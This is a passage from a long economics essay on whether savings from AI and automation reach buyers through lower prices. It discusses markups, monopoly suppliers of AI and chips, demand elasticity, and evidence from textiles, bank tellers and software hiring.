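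In a 2004 paper, Nordhaus estimated how much of each productivity gain firms kept as profit beyond a normal return on their capital. He used productivity and profit figures for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than data on individual inventions. He put the share firms kept at about 7 percent at first, shrinking by about 20 percent a year as others caught up. At that rate, innovators keep less than 1 percent of the yearly gain after ten years.

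Buyers would get nearly all the saving from automation if it worked the same way, but there are reasons to doubt that it will. The estimate is an average over every kind of improvement, including easily copied ones such as better ways of organising a warehouse. A technology that costs billions of dollars to build could stay under the control of a few companies for much longer. The data also end before companies such as Google and Amazon earned large profits. The result also depends on what counts as a normal return, because only profits above that return are attributed to innovation.

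ITIF adds that innovators' profits on successful products also have to pay for their failures. Only 13.8 percent of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval in the United States. A firm that expected competitors to take its whole margin at once might never have developed the machine, so some delay in passing the saving on to buyers may be necessary for there to be a saving at all.

Studies of industrial robots look at automation directly. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other reasons an industry might do well, they used the fact that robots suit some tasks much better than others. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, or about 5 percent over the whole period. They also estimate that robots lowered output prices, which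 means at least some of the saving reached the industries' customers.

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, find that buyers and manufacturers both gained when French manufacturers invested in modern equipment. Consumer prices fell, profits rose and wages did not change. They used data from 1995 to 2017 to study what happened when foreign machine makers became more productive, which made equipment cheaper for the French firms that already bought from them. One would expect lower prices together with higher profits from firms with some market power. Sales and exports also rose, so some of the buyers who paid less were presumably abroad.

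Alessandra Bonfiglioli, Rosario Crinò, Harald Fadinger and Gino Gancia reached a less optimistic conclusion about French firms that imported industrial robots between 1994 and 2013. Exposure to robots made firms more productive but had only a weak effect on their sales. If the firms had cut their prices a lot, they should have sold more, so the economists suggest that buyers may not have received the whole gain.

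The two French studies differ more on jobs than on prices. Aghion and colleagues find that investment raised employment, while Bonfiglioli and her co-authors find that exposure to robots reduced it. This may be partly because modern manufacturing equipment includes many machines that are not robots and replace fewer people. The price findings are compatible, because prices can fall by less than costs. But Bonfiglioli and her co-authors inferred incomplete pass-through from weak sales, which could also mean that customers didn't respond much to lower prices.

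### The rise in measured markups

If firms have more market power than they used to, evidence from the twentieth century may overstate how much of the saving reaches buyers. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average markup of listed American companies rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The typical company's markup hardly changed. The increase came from companies with already high markups, which raised them further and gained market share.

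Other economists dispute the size of the increase in markups, mainly because nobody observes the cost of producing an extra unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger inferred markups from the ratio of a company's sales to its cost of goods sold, which covers materials and production workers' wages but leaves out much of what companies spend on management, marketing and software. James Traina included such spending in a 2018 paper and found only a modest rise.

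Automation makes this problem worse. In the running example, a competitive firm with the $2 machine charges $6 and makes no extra profit. But if its accounts treat the $4 of wages as cost of goods sold and the machine as capital, the ratio of its sales to its cost of goods sold rises from 1 to 1.5. An economist who didn't adjust for the change in technology would conclude that the markup had risen by 50 percent, even though buyers had received the whole saving.

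Hendrik Döpper, Alexander MacKay, Nathan Miller and Joel Stiebale estimated markups without using company accounts. They took prices and quantities for products in more than 100 categories of American consumer goods from 2006 to 2019, and inferred costs by assuming that firms maximised profit. They, too, found that markups had risen, mostly because costs fell and prices did not follow. This finding is harder to dismiss as an accounting problem, and it would weaken the case that lower prices compensate for displaced labour. However, it depends on whether they correctly estimated how buyers respond to prices.

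### How AI could change markups

Two economic models from 2026 examine how AI affects prices. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), an incomplete draft from the San Francisco Fed, models an economy in which large firms charge higher markups because their customers are less sensitive to price. Using AI has a fixed cost that large firms can more easily afford, so they adopt it first.

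In the model, better or cheaper AI lets the large firms that already use it cut their costs and gain market share. It also makes AI worth paying for at some smaller firms, which then take market share back. The first effect is stronger until about 15 percent of firms use AI, and the second is stronger after that. The Census Bureau's survey put American adoption at about 18 percent in the winter of 2025–26, so Firooz and colleagues expect sales to become less concentrated in large firms as AI spreads further.

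Lower concentration doesn't necessarily bring lower markups, though. If AI spreads because the technology gets cheaper, the average markup in the model keeps rising, because firms that use AI cut their prices by less than their costs fall. If it spreads because the fixed cost of adopting it falls, the average markup eventually declines, because small firms with low markups gain customers. Buyers can be better off even when markups rise. The monopolist with straight-line demand cut its price by $2 while raising its markup from 1.5 to about 2.2.

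To see which case fits better, Firooz and colleagues used job advertisements that ask for AI skills as a sign of adoption. In industries where the share of these advertisements grew by one standard deviation more, markups rose about 5 percent more between 2010 and 2018 and about 4 percent more between 2019 and 2025. In the later period, adoption was still linked to markups but no longer to concentration. They take this to mean that cheaper AI has been the main driver. But these are correlations across fewer than 90 industries, and the markups are calculated from sales and the cost of goods sold. Firms that replace production workers with software would show rising markups on this measure even if they passed the whole saving on to buyers, so the evidence for a real increase is weak.

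Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, considers pass-through in the short run, when many firms have not yet changed their prices. Pricing software makes frequent price changes cheaper. In the model, if the share of firms that keep their prices unchanged in a given quarter fell from three-quarters to one-half, and nothing else changed, inflation would respond almost six times as strongly to a change in costs.

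But AI could also discourage price cuts by making it easier for firms to watch their competitors. A firm that watches closely may see little reason to cut its price while theirs stay the same. Lenzu also cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other. On the other hand, AI could help shoppers compare prices and help new firms enter a market. Lenzu concludes that the net effect is ambiguous. For buyers, the effect on competition probably matters more than the speed of repricing, since faster repricing brings a saving forward by a few months, while algorithms that avoid undercutting each other could prevent it.

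## When one supplier controls the automating technology

In the running example, firms have so far paid $2 a unit for a machine that costs $2 a unit to provide. Suppose instead that a single company owns the technology and charges a fee on every unit made with it. A firm that uses the machine still pays $4 a unit in wages, and without the machine each unit would cost it $10, so it will accept any fee up to $6. The supplier charges just under $6. Competition between the firms keeps the product's price at their cost, which is still almost $10.

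The product's workers lose $6,000 a year, as before. Of the $6,000 that firms now pay for the machine, $2,000 covers the cost of providing it and the supplier keeps the other $4,000, so buyers get nothing. Say's argument that competition passes the saving on to buyers fails here even if hundreds of firms make the product, because they all pay the same fee. The owner of a general technology could do this in many industries at once, whereas an ordinary monopolist controls only one product.

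To capture the whole saving, the supplier needs to know what each customer saves. Suppose a machine replaces $6 of labour per unit of one product and $9 per unit of another. If the supplier charges everyone $6 a unit, the makers of the second product save $3, and competition leads them to pass that on to their buyers. To take the $3 as well, the supplier has to charge each industry a different fee.

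### Drastic inventions

A supplier may also choose to lower the price if that brings in enough extra sales. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow worked out when this happens by asking how much an inventor can earn from licensing a cheaper method to a competitive industry. If nobody could use the old method, the inventor would set the fee that leads to the monopoly price. Economists call an invention drastic if that price is lower than the cost of the old method. Firms then have no reason to return to the old method, and buyers pay less than before. If the monopoly price is higher than the old cost, the invention is non-drastic. Firms would return to the old method at that price, so the inventor sets a fee that keeps the price just below the old cost.

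When demand has the same elasticity *e* at every price, the monopoly price is the new unit cost times *e*/(*e* − 1), as in the last section. The new unit cost is $6, so the price falls below $10 only if the elasticity is above 2.5, which is high for the product of a whole industry. At an elasticity of 4, the price is $8. Sales rise from 1,000 units to about 2,440, and the supplier earns about $4,880, compared with $4,000 if it kept the price at $10.

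More generally, the invention is drastic if it cuts unit cost by more than a fraction 1/*e*, where *e* is the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 2, the cost must fall by more than half. If the elasticity is 1 or lower, no invention is drastic, however much it cuts cost.

| Price elasticity of demand | Price with the $2 machine | Price with the six-cent machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
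| 2 | $10.00 | $8.12 |
| 4 | $8.00 | $5.41 |
| Any, with competing suppliers | $6.00 | $4.06 |

A single supplier weakens the case for Benjamin Jones's hope that AI will far outperform workers. When suppliers compete, the six-cent machine is much better for buyers than the $2 machine. But with one supplier and an elasticity of 1.5, the six-cent machine raises the supplier's profit from $4,000 to $5,940 and leaves the price unchanged.

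### What happens when wages can fall

The example holds wages fixed. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) lets them change in a model of a small country that buys its AI from a foreign supplier. The country has skilled and unskilled workers and two sectors, both of which sell only at home. One sector consists of many firms with slightly different products, and new firms can enter freely. It employs both kinds of workers before it adopts AI and only skilled workers afterwards. The other sector doesn't use AI and employs both kinds throughout.

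The supplier can charge a usage fee or an access fee. Firms pay a usage fee on each unit of output, so it raises their unit costs, and they pass it on to buyers with their usual markup. An access fee is a fixed amount that a firm pays to use AI. It makes running a firm more expensive, so fewer firms enter and buyers have fewer products to choose from. At a given national income, an access fee as large as a firm's other fixed costs halves the number of firms.

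Athey and Scott Morton use the term "adoption frontier" for the highest combinations of access fee and usage fee that firms will accept. With no access fee, the highest usage fee firms will accept is the unit cost of the old method minus the cost of the labour they still need with AI, which is $10 − $4 = $6 in the running example. Any access fee lowers that maximum.

The frontier moves, however, because it depends on wages after everyone has adopted AI. The unskilled workers who lose their jobs all have to find work in the other sector, where each additional worker adds less to output, so their wage falls. This makes the old method cheaper, and the supplier has to lower its fee to stop firms going back to it. If the displaced workers' wage falls by 20 percent, for example, the old method costs $4 + $4.80 = $8.80, the highest fee the supplier can charge drops from $6 to $4.80, and the product's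 price falls from $10 to $8.80. Buyers pay 12 percent less, but only because labour has become cheaper. A worker whose pay has fallen by 20 percent is worse off even if he spends all of it on this product.

In pricing theory, a monopolist should usually keep usage fees low and take its profit through access fees, since a fixed charge doesn't discourage use. In this model, an access fee reduces the number of firms, so the supplier typically uses both fees. It raises them until they reach the frontier, unless higher fees would shrink the country's income too much. If a regulator caps one fee, the supplier raises the other.

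### Double harm

The most surprising result is what Athey and Scott Morton call double harm. Displaced workers can lose when AI arrives at a low price, because their wages fall, and lose again when the supplier raises the price. Firms usually rehire people when machines become expensive, but adoption in this model is all or nothing. As long as the fees stay inside the frontier, a slightly higher price for AI makes the product more expensive without getting anyone rehired.

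The second loss is not certain. When AI becomes more expensive, the adopting sector shrinks and some of its skilled workers move to the other sector. If the other sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in fixed proportions, their arrival increases demand for unskilled workers, whose wages may rise more than prices. If the two kinds of workers are close substitutes, both groups lose. If they are perfect substitutes and households spend half their income on the adopting sector's products, a fee increase equal to 10 percent of unit cost lowers everyone's real wage by about 5 percent.

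But if the two kinds of workers are close substitutes, crowding into the other sector hardly lowers unskilled wages, so the first loss is small. Double harm is probably most likely when they can replace each other to some extent but not easily.

The fall in national income depends on the supplier being foreign, because its fees then leave the country and households have less to spend in either sector. With a domestic supplier, prices would still be higher, the choice of products smaller and displaced workers' wages lower. Athey and Scott Morton suggest that foreign ownership is also a fair approximation when a domestic supplier's profits don't circulate widely. Whether the owners live abroad or at home makes little difference to a displaced worker with no shares, except that wealthy owners at home may hire him.

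Double harm can also occur without foreign ownership. In a simpler version of the model, both sectors sell at fixed world prices, and those prices and the AI fee determine wages regardless of who owns the supplier. Double harm in this version requires an unusual pattern, in which the adopting sector relies mainly on unskilled workers when AI is expensive, on skilled workers when it is moderately priced, and on unskilled workers again when it is very cheap. National income in this version always rises when AI gets cheaper.

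Another reason to doubt the size of the national loss in the main model is that both sectors sell only at home, so the country has no export revenue to pay the foreign supplier. Firms' only revenue is household spending, and households' only income is wages and domestic licence fees, so the accounts balance only if the AI fees are zero. A real country would have to export more or sell assets to foreigners. Exports would create some demand for displaced workers, so the model probably overstates their losses and the country's.

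### Can better automation reduce output?

Everyone keeps working in Athey and Scott Morton's model, whereas *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) describes an economy in which people stop working and better automation lowers total output for a time. A single firm makes everything and is the only employer. It has a fixed amount of capital, which it can combine with workers or, once automation is good enough, use without them. Workers own no capital or shares, and they stay at home if the wage falls below a minimum.

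With Barkan's parameters, the firm at first produces about 100 units and pays about 45 of them in wages. Improvements in automation change nothing until capital becomes more productive alone than with workers. The firm then soon employs nobody. It now produces only about 60 units but keeps them all, so its income before paying for capital has risen from 55 to 60 while total output has fallen by 40 percent. As the technology improves further, output recovers, and it passes its old level once automation is about two-thirds more productive than when the last worker left.

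Barkan's result closely resembles Ricardo's example of the capitalist who builds a machine. Both results require a wage floor, which is subsistence in Ricardo's case and the lowest wage people will accept in Barkan's.

Barkan attributes the result to a lack of competition, but his equations suggest that the lowest wage people will accept matters more. In his model, workers want at least 2 units of output for each unit of labour. Once automation is good enough, hiring a worker and giving him some of the capital adds less than 2 units to what that capital would produce on its own. Competing employers would stop hiring at the same point, and output would fall by about as much. If people kept working for whatever they could get, output would not fall, with or without competition.

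So the model shows that output can fall, but it is of little use for understanding monopoly. Barkan himself notes that output doesn't fall under some parameters, and that the model is too simple to fit to data. The firm in the model also can't buy more capital, though doing so would shorten any slump.

### The supplier spends its profits too

In the running example, the sole supplier's owners spend or invest the $4,000 it earns, and Bastiat would have expected them to hire the displaced workers with it. The sums are the same as when a firm's own owners keep the saving. If two-thirds of all the redirected money becomes wages, total pay falls by $2,000 whether or not suppliers compete, but with a sole supplier workers get nothing back through lower prices. The point that profits get spent is therefore a reasonable answer to the fear of fewer jobs, but not to the fear of lower real wages.

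Even the answer about jobs depends on what the owners buy:

- If they buy personal services, and 90 percent of the price becomes wages, total pay falls by only about $1,070.
- If they buy products made with their own machine, each $10 they spend includes just $4 of wages. Total pay then falls by about $3,070.
- If they bid for land that already exists, the money goes to landowners and nobody has to produce anything. Workers gain only if the landowners spend the money on something that takes labour.

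If the supplier is foreign, the money comes back when foreigners buy the country's exports or assets. Exports can employ the displaced workers, but people abroad then consume what those workers make. All of this assumes that somebody spends the profits. If the owners save more than anyone wants to borrow and invest, total spending can fall.

AI companies currently spend nearly all their revenue, much of it on computing. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Building data centres employs electricians and construction workers, but chips are a large part of the cost, and how much of the money spent on them becomes wages depends on the chip makers' profit margins.

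### How much AI companies charge

The sole supplier in the running example charges almost as much as the labour it replaces, but AI companies in late 2026 charge far less than that for much of what their models do. They price most services by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Sacra puts the price of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Sonnet 5.5, a faster and simpler model, costs a fifth as much.

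A person who writes 1,000 words in an hour produces about 1,300 tokens. Fable 5.1 would produce the same amount of text for under 7 cents. Even if the model used a hundred times as many tokens on reading and reasoning, it would cost about $6.50, less than an hour's pay for most writers in rich countries. Employers may still have to pay someone to check the result, but that money doesn't go to the AI company.

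Charging by the token also makes it hard to take the whole saving from every customer, because a token costs the same whether it replaces a lawyer's work or a clerk's. According to Sacra, such usage charges brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A supplier could get around the uniform price by selling each profession a separate product. Anthropic has started to do so with Claude for Legal, which competes with some of the companies that buy its models.

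Prices for a given level of AI ability have fallen very quickly. Goldstein and Salib point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor.

Even a monopolist cuts its price when its costs fall, so falling prices don't prove that a market is competitive. Whether suppliers charge much above cost matters more.

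### What the suppliers earn

In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which revealed its finances. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports an operating margin of 10 percent in the first half of the year, excluding share-based pay and some other non-cash costs. The ratio of revenue to computing spending rose from about 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. According to Sacra, the ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because the company had to rent expensive short-term capacity. If share-based pay and charitable contributions count as costs, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

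By comparison, the sole supplier in the running example takes in three times what the machine costs to provide. Anthropic took in 1.72 times its computing costs, before paying its staff. OpenAI was much further from monopoly profits in 2025. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes.

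However, a company with low profits can still charge high markups. Its computing costs include training new models as well as answering customers' requests, so the price of a request may be well above the cost of answering it. The difference pays for research and training instead of dividends. Buyers don't get lower prices today, but they may get better or cheaper models later. If the company beat its competitors and no longer had to spend so much on new models, the same prices would make it very profitable.

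The companies compete for the same customers. Sacra reports that many businesses use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to stronger models from its rivals. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue.

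Suppliers have also committed to pay for computing capacity before knowing whether customers will want it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its cloud contracts could squeeze its margins if demand slows. A company that must pay for a large amount of capacity whether or not it is used has a strong reason to cut prices rather than leave it idle.

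### Is AI a natural monopoly?

This competition might not last. Some legal scholars fear that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could, because models are expensive to train but cheap to run, and because data from a popular model's users could help improve it. The leading firm would then spread its training costs over more customers and extend its lead.

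Goldstein and Salib reply that the leader's advantage disappears quickly. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million. The lower figure leaves out the research that made it possible, but others could then copy the method. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. The leader can therefore charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its model can do and free models can't yet.

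According to Goldstein and Salib, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the best models of about six months earlier. If such lags persist, a sole supplier can't charge a monopoly price for any particular ability for long. Users of the newest abilities will always pay more, though, and those may be the abilities that displace workers.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data gives the leader much advantage. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which requires good problems more than it requires users. Customers also have different tastes, and some prefer one company's model for writing and another's for code.

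Their argument about costs is weaker than it was. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion, and conclude that entry costs little relative to the size of the market. By November 2026, according to Sacra, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to computing, most of it over many years. Few companies could match that. But much of this capacity may go to serving customers, and needing twice as much capacity to serve twice as many customers does not create a natural monopoly.

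A larger threat to competition is that AI might speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. If being ahead in AI helped a company make the next advance sooner, its lead could grow, and cheap imitations would no longer hold prices down. DeepSeek's success doesn't rule this out, because people did most of the research at the time.

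### Chips

The sole supplier can also be a company that supplies the AI companies, such as a chip manufacturer. Suppose several AI companies compete in the running example and charge no more than their costs, but all need chips from one manufacturer. The manufacturer can then charge them almost $6 for every unit their customers make, and the product still costs $10. Athey and Scott Morton warn that a bottleneck at any stage of AI production can lead to high final prices.

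Goldstein and Salib concede that the chip business is more concentrated than the market for AI models. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of those chips for other companies. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, still earns high margins, although AMD, Intel and Google are competing with it.

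Google is furthest along in designing its own chips. It trains and runs its models on them, and Sacra reports that Anthropic has agreed to lease Google chips as well. This gives AI companies an alternative to Nvidia, but the new designs still depend on TSMC and ASML. As of late 2026, a supplier able to keep most of the saving from automation therefore seems more likely to emerge among chipmakers than among companies that sell models.

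## Whether cheaper products sell enough more to keep their workers

Suppose suppliers do compete, and the price in the running example falls from $10 to $6. Most of the calculations so far have held sales at 1,000 units, so the product's workers were bound to lose $6,000. But people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper, and if they buy enough more, the firm will need all its workers again.

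The economist James Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs: The Role of Demand*, derives the usual rule for whether sales rise enough to maintain employment. Employment is the number of units sold times the labour in each unit. Bessen assumes that labour is the only cost and that competition keeps the price equal to cost, so if labour per unit falls by 1 percent, the price also falls by 1 percent. Sales then rise by *e* percent, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand, and employment changes by about *e* − 1 percent. Jobs grow if the elasticity is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

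This rule is too generous to automation, because buyers also have to pay for the machine. In the running example, labour per unit falls by 60 percent but the price falls by only 40 percent. Keeping everyone employed takes sales of 2,500 units, or 2.5 times as many as before. If the elasticity is the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of (10/6)^*e*, so the elasticity has to be at least

ln 2.5 / ln(10/6) ≈ 1.8.

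| Price elasticity of demand | Units sold at $6 | Jobs (100 before the machine) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,291 | 52 |
| 1 | 1,667 | 67 |
| 1.5 | 2,152 | 86 |
| 1.8 | 2,508 | 100 |
| 2.5 | 3,586 | 143 |

With an elasticity of 1, buyers still spend $10,000 on the product, but a third of the money now pays for machines, so a third of the jobs go. (Making the machines also employs people, though usually different ones.)

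A cheaper machine brings the threshold elasticity back towards 1. It is about 1.02 with the six-cent machine but almost 15 with the $5.40 machine, and hardly any product has demand that elastic. The size of the workforce also depends on the machine suppliers' market power. If the elasticity is 4 and suppliers of the $2 machine compete, the workforce triples. With the same elasticity, a sole supplier would set its fee so that the product costs $8, and the workforce would shrink by about 2 percent.

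The threshold is also much higher for workers whose pay is a small part of the price. Suppose that the 10 cents of corn in a $4 bag of chips all paid farm wages, and that a free machine halved the labour needed. The bag would cost $3.95, and sales would have to double to keep the farmhands employed, which would require an elasticity of about 55.

### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen applied his model to three American industries, starting in 1810 for cotton cloth, 1860 for steel and 1910 for cars. In all three, employment grew for decades while productivity rose quickly, but employment later fell. Over the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so making the cloth took more than three times as much labour. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in mills weaving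 cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the steel industry.

In *Automation and jobs*, a later summary of his research, Bessen thinks the reversal came from a change in demand. Faster automation doesn't explain it, because productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes, so people bought a lot more cloth when it got cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts had much less effect.

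On the straight-line demand curve from earlier, nobody buys at $20, and each dollar off the price adds 100 sales. Suppose that labour is the only cost and that the labour needed to make each unit keeps halving.

| Price | Units sold | Total wages | Elasticity at this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18.00 | 200 | $3,600 | 9 |
| $9.00 | 1,100 | $9,900 | 0.8 |
| $4.50 | 1,550 | $6,975 | 0.3 |
| $2.25 | 1,775 | $3,994 | 0.1 |

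The first halving nearly triples the wages paid, because many people had been unable to afford the product. The next two halvings cut wages by more than half, because most people who want the product already have it. In Bessen's model, people put different values on different uses of a product and buy it for every use worth more than the price. He proves that, for several common patterns of values, the elasticity of demand falls from above 1 to below 1 as the price drops.

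He estimates that elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Even in 1810, cotton's elasticity was only a little above the 1.8 that workers in the running example would need to keep their jobs.

The model accounts for more than 98 percent of the variation in consumption per person, but consumption, productivity and income all grew for more than a century, and many curves that rise steeply and then flatten would fit such data well. The model also assumes a link between the effects of income and price, so it can't cleanly separate them. Bessen's best argument that prices mattered more is that productivity grew much more than income. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per person in the United States rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold.

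Some of the early growth also displaced other producers. Families had made much of their cloth at home, so factory jobs partly replaced unpaid work. A growing industry can still harm particular workers, as it did Britain's handloom weavers when factory weaving expanded. Foreign competition probably explains some of the later decline, since employment fell below the model's predictions after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles.

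### Coal and the Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Steam power became cheaper because it took less coal, and people found so many new uses for it that total coal consumption rose. Optimists about AI often apply this idea, known as the Jevons paradox, to jobs. They argue that if AI makes programmers more productive, people will want so much more software that employers will need more programmers.

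In this analogy, the worker is the coal. A tool that helps a worker produce more is like a better steam engine, and demand for the worker grows if the elasticity is above 1. But a machine that takes over the worker's tasks is more like a waterwheel that replaces the steam engine. People may use far more power and still burn less coal. In the running example with an elasticity of 1.5, sales more than double, but 14 percent of the jobs disappear.

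According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the paradox increases demand for an occupation only if buyers respond strongly to price and technology is a poor substitute for the workers. People who cite the paradox often argue only for the first condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for employment to avoid falling, output has to grow at least as fast as output per worker.

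If a machine does the whole job, selling more of the product doesn't bring any of the work back. Bessen thought in 2018 that this was rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. He expected AI to automate only parts of most jobs over the next 10 or 20 years, because AI then failed badly at many tasks. That now looks much less likely. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the length of software tasks that leading AI agents complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. The highest estimate, for a model released in April 2026, was for tasks that take a skilled person about 17 hours.

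### Bank tellers and cash machines

The most popular modern example of automation preserving jobs comes from Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*. Banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s, and by 2015 the United States had more than 400,000. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent to compete for customers. According to Conversable Economist's summary of Bessen's data, the total number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly.

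On the urban figures, though, the total number of tellers fell by about 7 percent, because there were 43 percent more branches but only 13 tellers per branch instead of 20. Banks also had other reasons to open branches. In 1994, for example, Congress made it much easier for them to expand into other states.

It isn't clear that cash machines made banking cheaper, either. *Delivering Deposit Services* (1994), an article from the Richmond Fed, concluded that banks had not achieved the cost savings they expected, although customers found the machines convenient and bank profits seemed to have risen slightly. Banks installed most of the machines later, so the savings may also have come later. But Bessen's own account depends little on lower prices for customers. He emphasises competition for market share and a change in the job, as tellers spent less time counting cash and more getting to know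 customers and selling them financial products.

Teller employment then fell steeply. The country had 520,000 tellers in 2014, and Metro's *Why bank tellers won't become extinct any time soon* reported an official forecast of 480,000 for 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page lists 339,200 in 2025, about 35 percent fewer than in 2014, and projects a further 13 percent fall by 2035. Job advertisements for tellers have dropped by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*.

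Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, blames the smartphone for the loss of teller jobs, and the Bureau's explanation is similar. Cash machines took over some of the work inside a branch, but customers who deposit cheques with their phones rarely need to visit one, so banks have been closing branches. Bessen's model of demand leaves out new substitutes such as phone banking, which can end an occupation's growth long before people have all the banking they want.

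### Software

Programming is probably the best test so far of whether demand can keep up with the output AI makes possible. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared developers who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers. Once adopters were using autonomous agents, they saved 180 percent more changes to their code, but they started only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

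That suggests a weak response to cheaper software, at least among consumers. Many apps were already free, so cheaper development could not lower their price, and people have only so many hours to spend on them. Demirer and colleagues also estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Such a low value is good for programmers' jobs, because AI can't easily replace the human part of the work, but it also limits how much cheaper finished software can get.

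Businesses may respond more strongly, but they don't necessarily need professional programmers for the extra software. In a 2026 McKinsey survey cited by Malo and colleagues, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. American national accounts don't show a shift away from buying, as purchased packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025. But the accounts value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they don't count any extra software that the same staff build with AI.

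*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides the best evidence on jobs. It studies GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 percent of American programmers. Early adopters were already hiring more people, so simply comparing firms with and without Copilot would be misleading. The paper instead compares firms by when they reviewed their GitHub contracts. All the firms used GitHub to manage their code, and their review schedules were set before Copilot existed. A review was a convenient time to add Copilot, and one year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted it than firms still waiting for theirs.

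Monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6 percent lower at firms that had already had their reviews. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring fell 29 percent, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39, at the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones didn't change. Hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals didn't change either, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation.

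Firms did not lay off more people, and their total technical headcount did not change over the first year. The missing hires amounted to less than 0.2 percent of a firm's workforce each quarter, so even a large fall in hiring takes a long time to reduce headcount noticeably.

These estimates include any extra programmers that firms hired because software had become cheaper to make. For junior engineers, that extra demand was clearly too small to make up for the work Copilot saved. But a year is a short time in which to plan new products, and people whom these firms didn't hire may have found jobs elsewhere. Firms with Copilot may also have taken business from competitors, in which case the effect on the whole market would be worse. The data end in June 2025, so they mostly reflect tools much weaker than the agents of late 2026. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

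Simpler measures also look bad for programmers, but AI is only part of the reason. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that employment of junior software developers had fallen 20 percent from its late-2022 peak by September 2025. Malo and colleagues cite an index of job advertisements on the website Indeed, set to 100 in February 2020, which stands at 78 for software and 104 for all jobs. Yet monthly hiring also fell sharply at firms that never adopted Copilot, from 2.7 percent of their workforce in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022 to wider conditions that also affected these firms.

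### Translation and radiology

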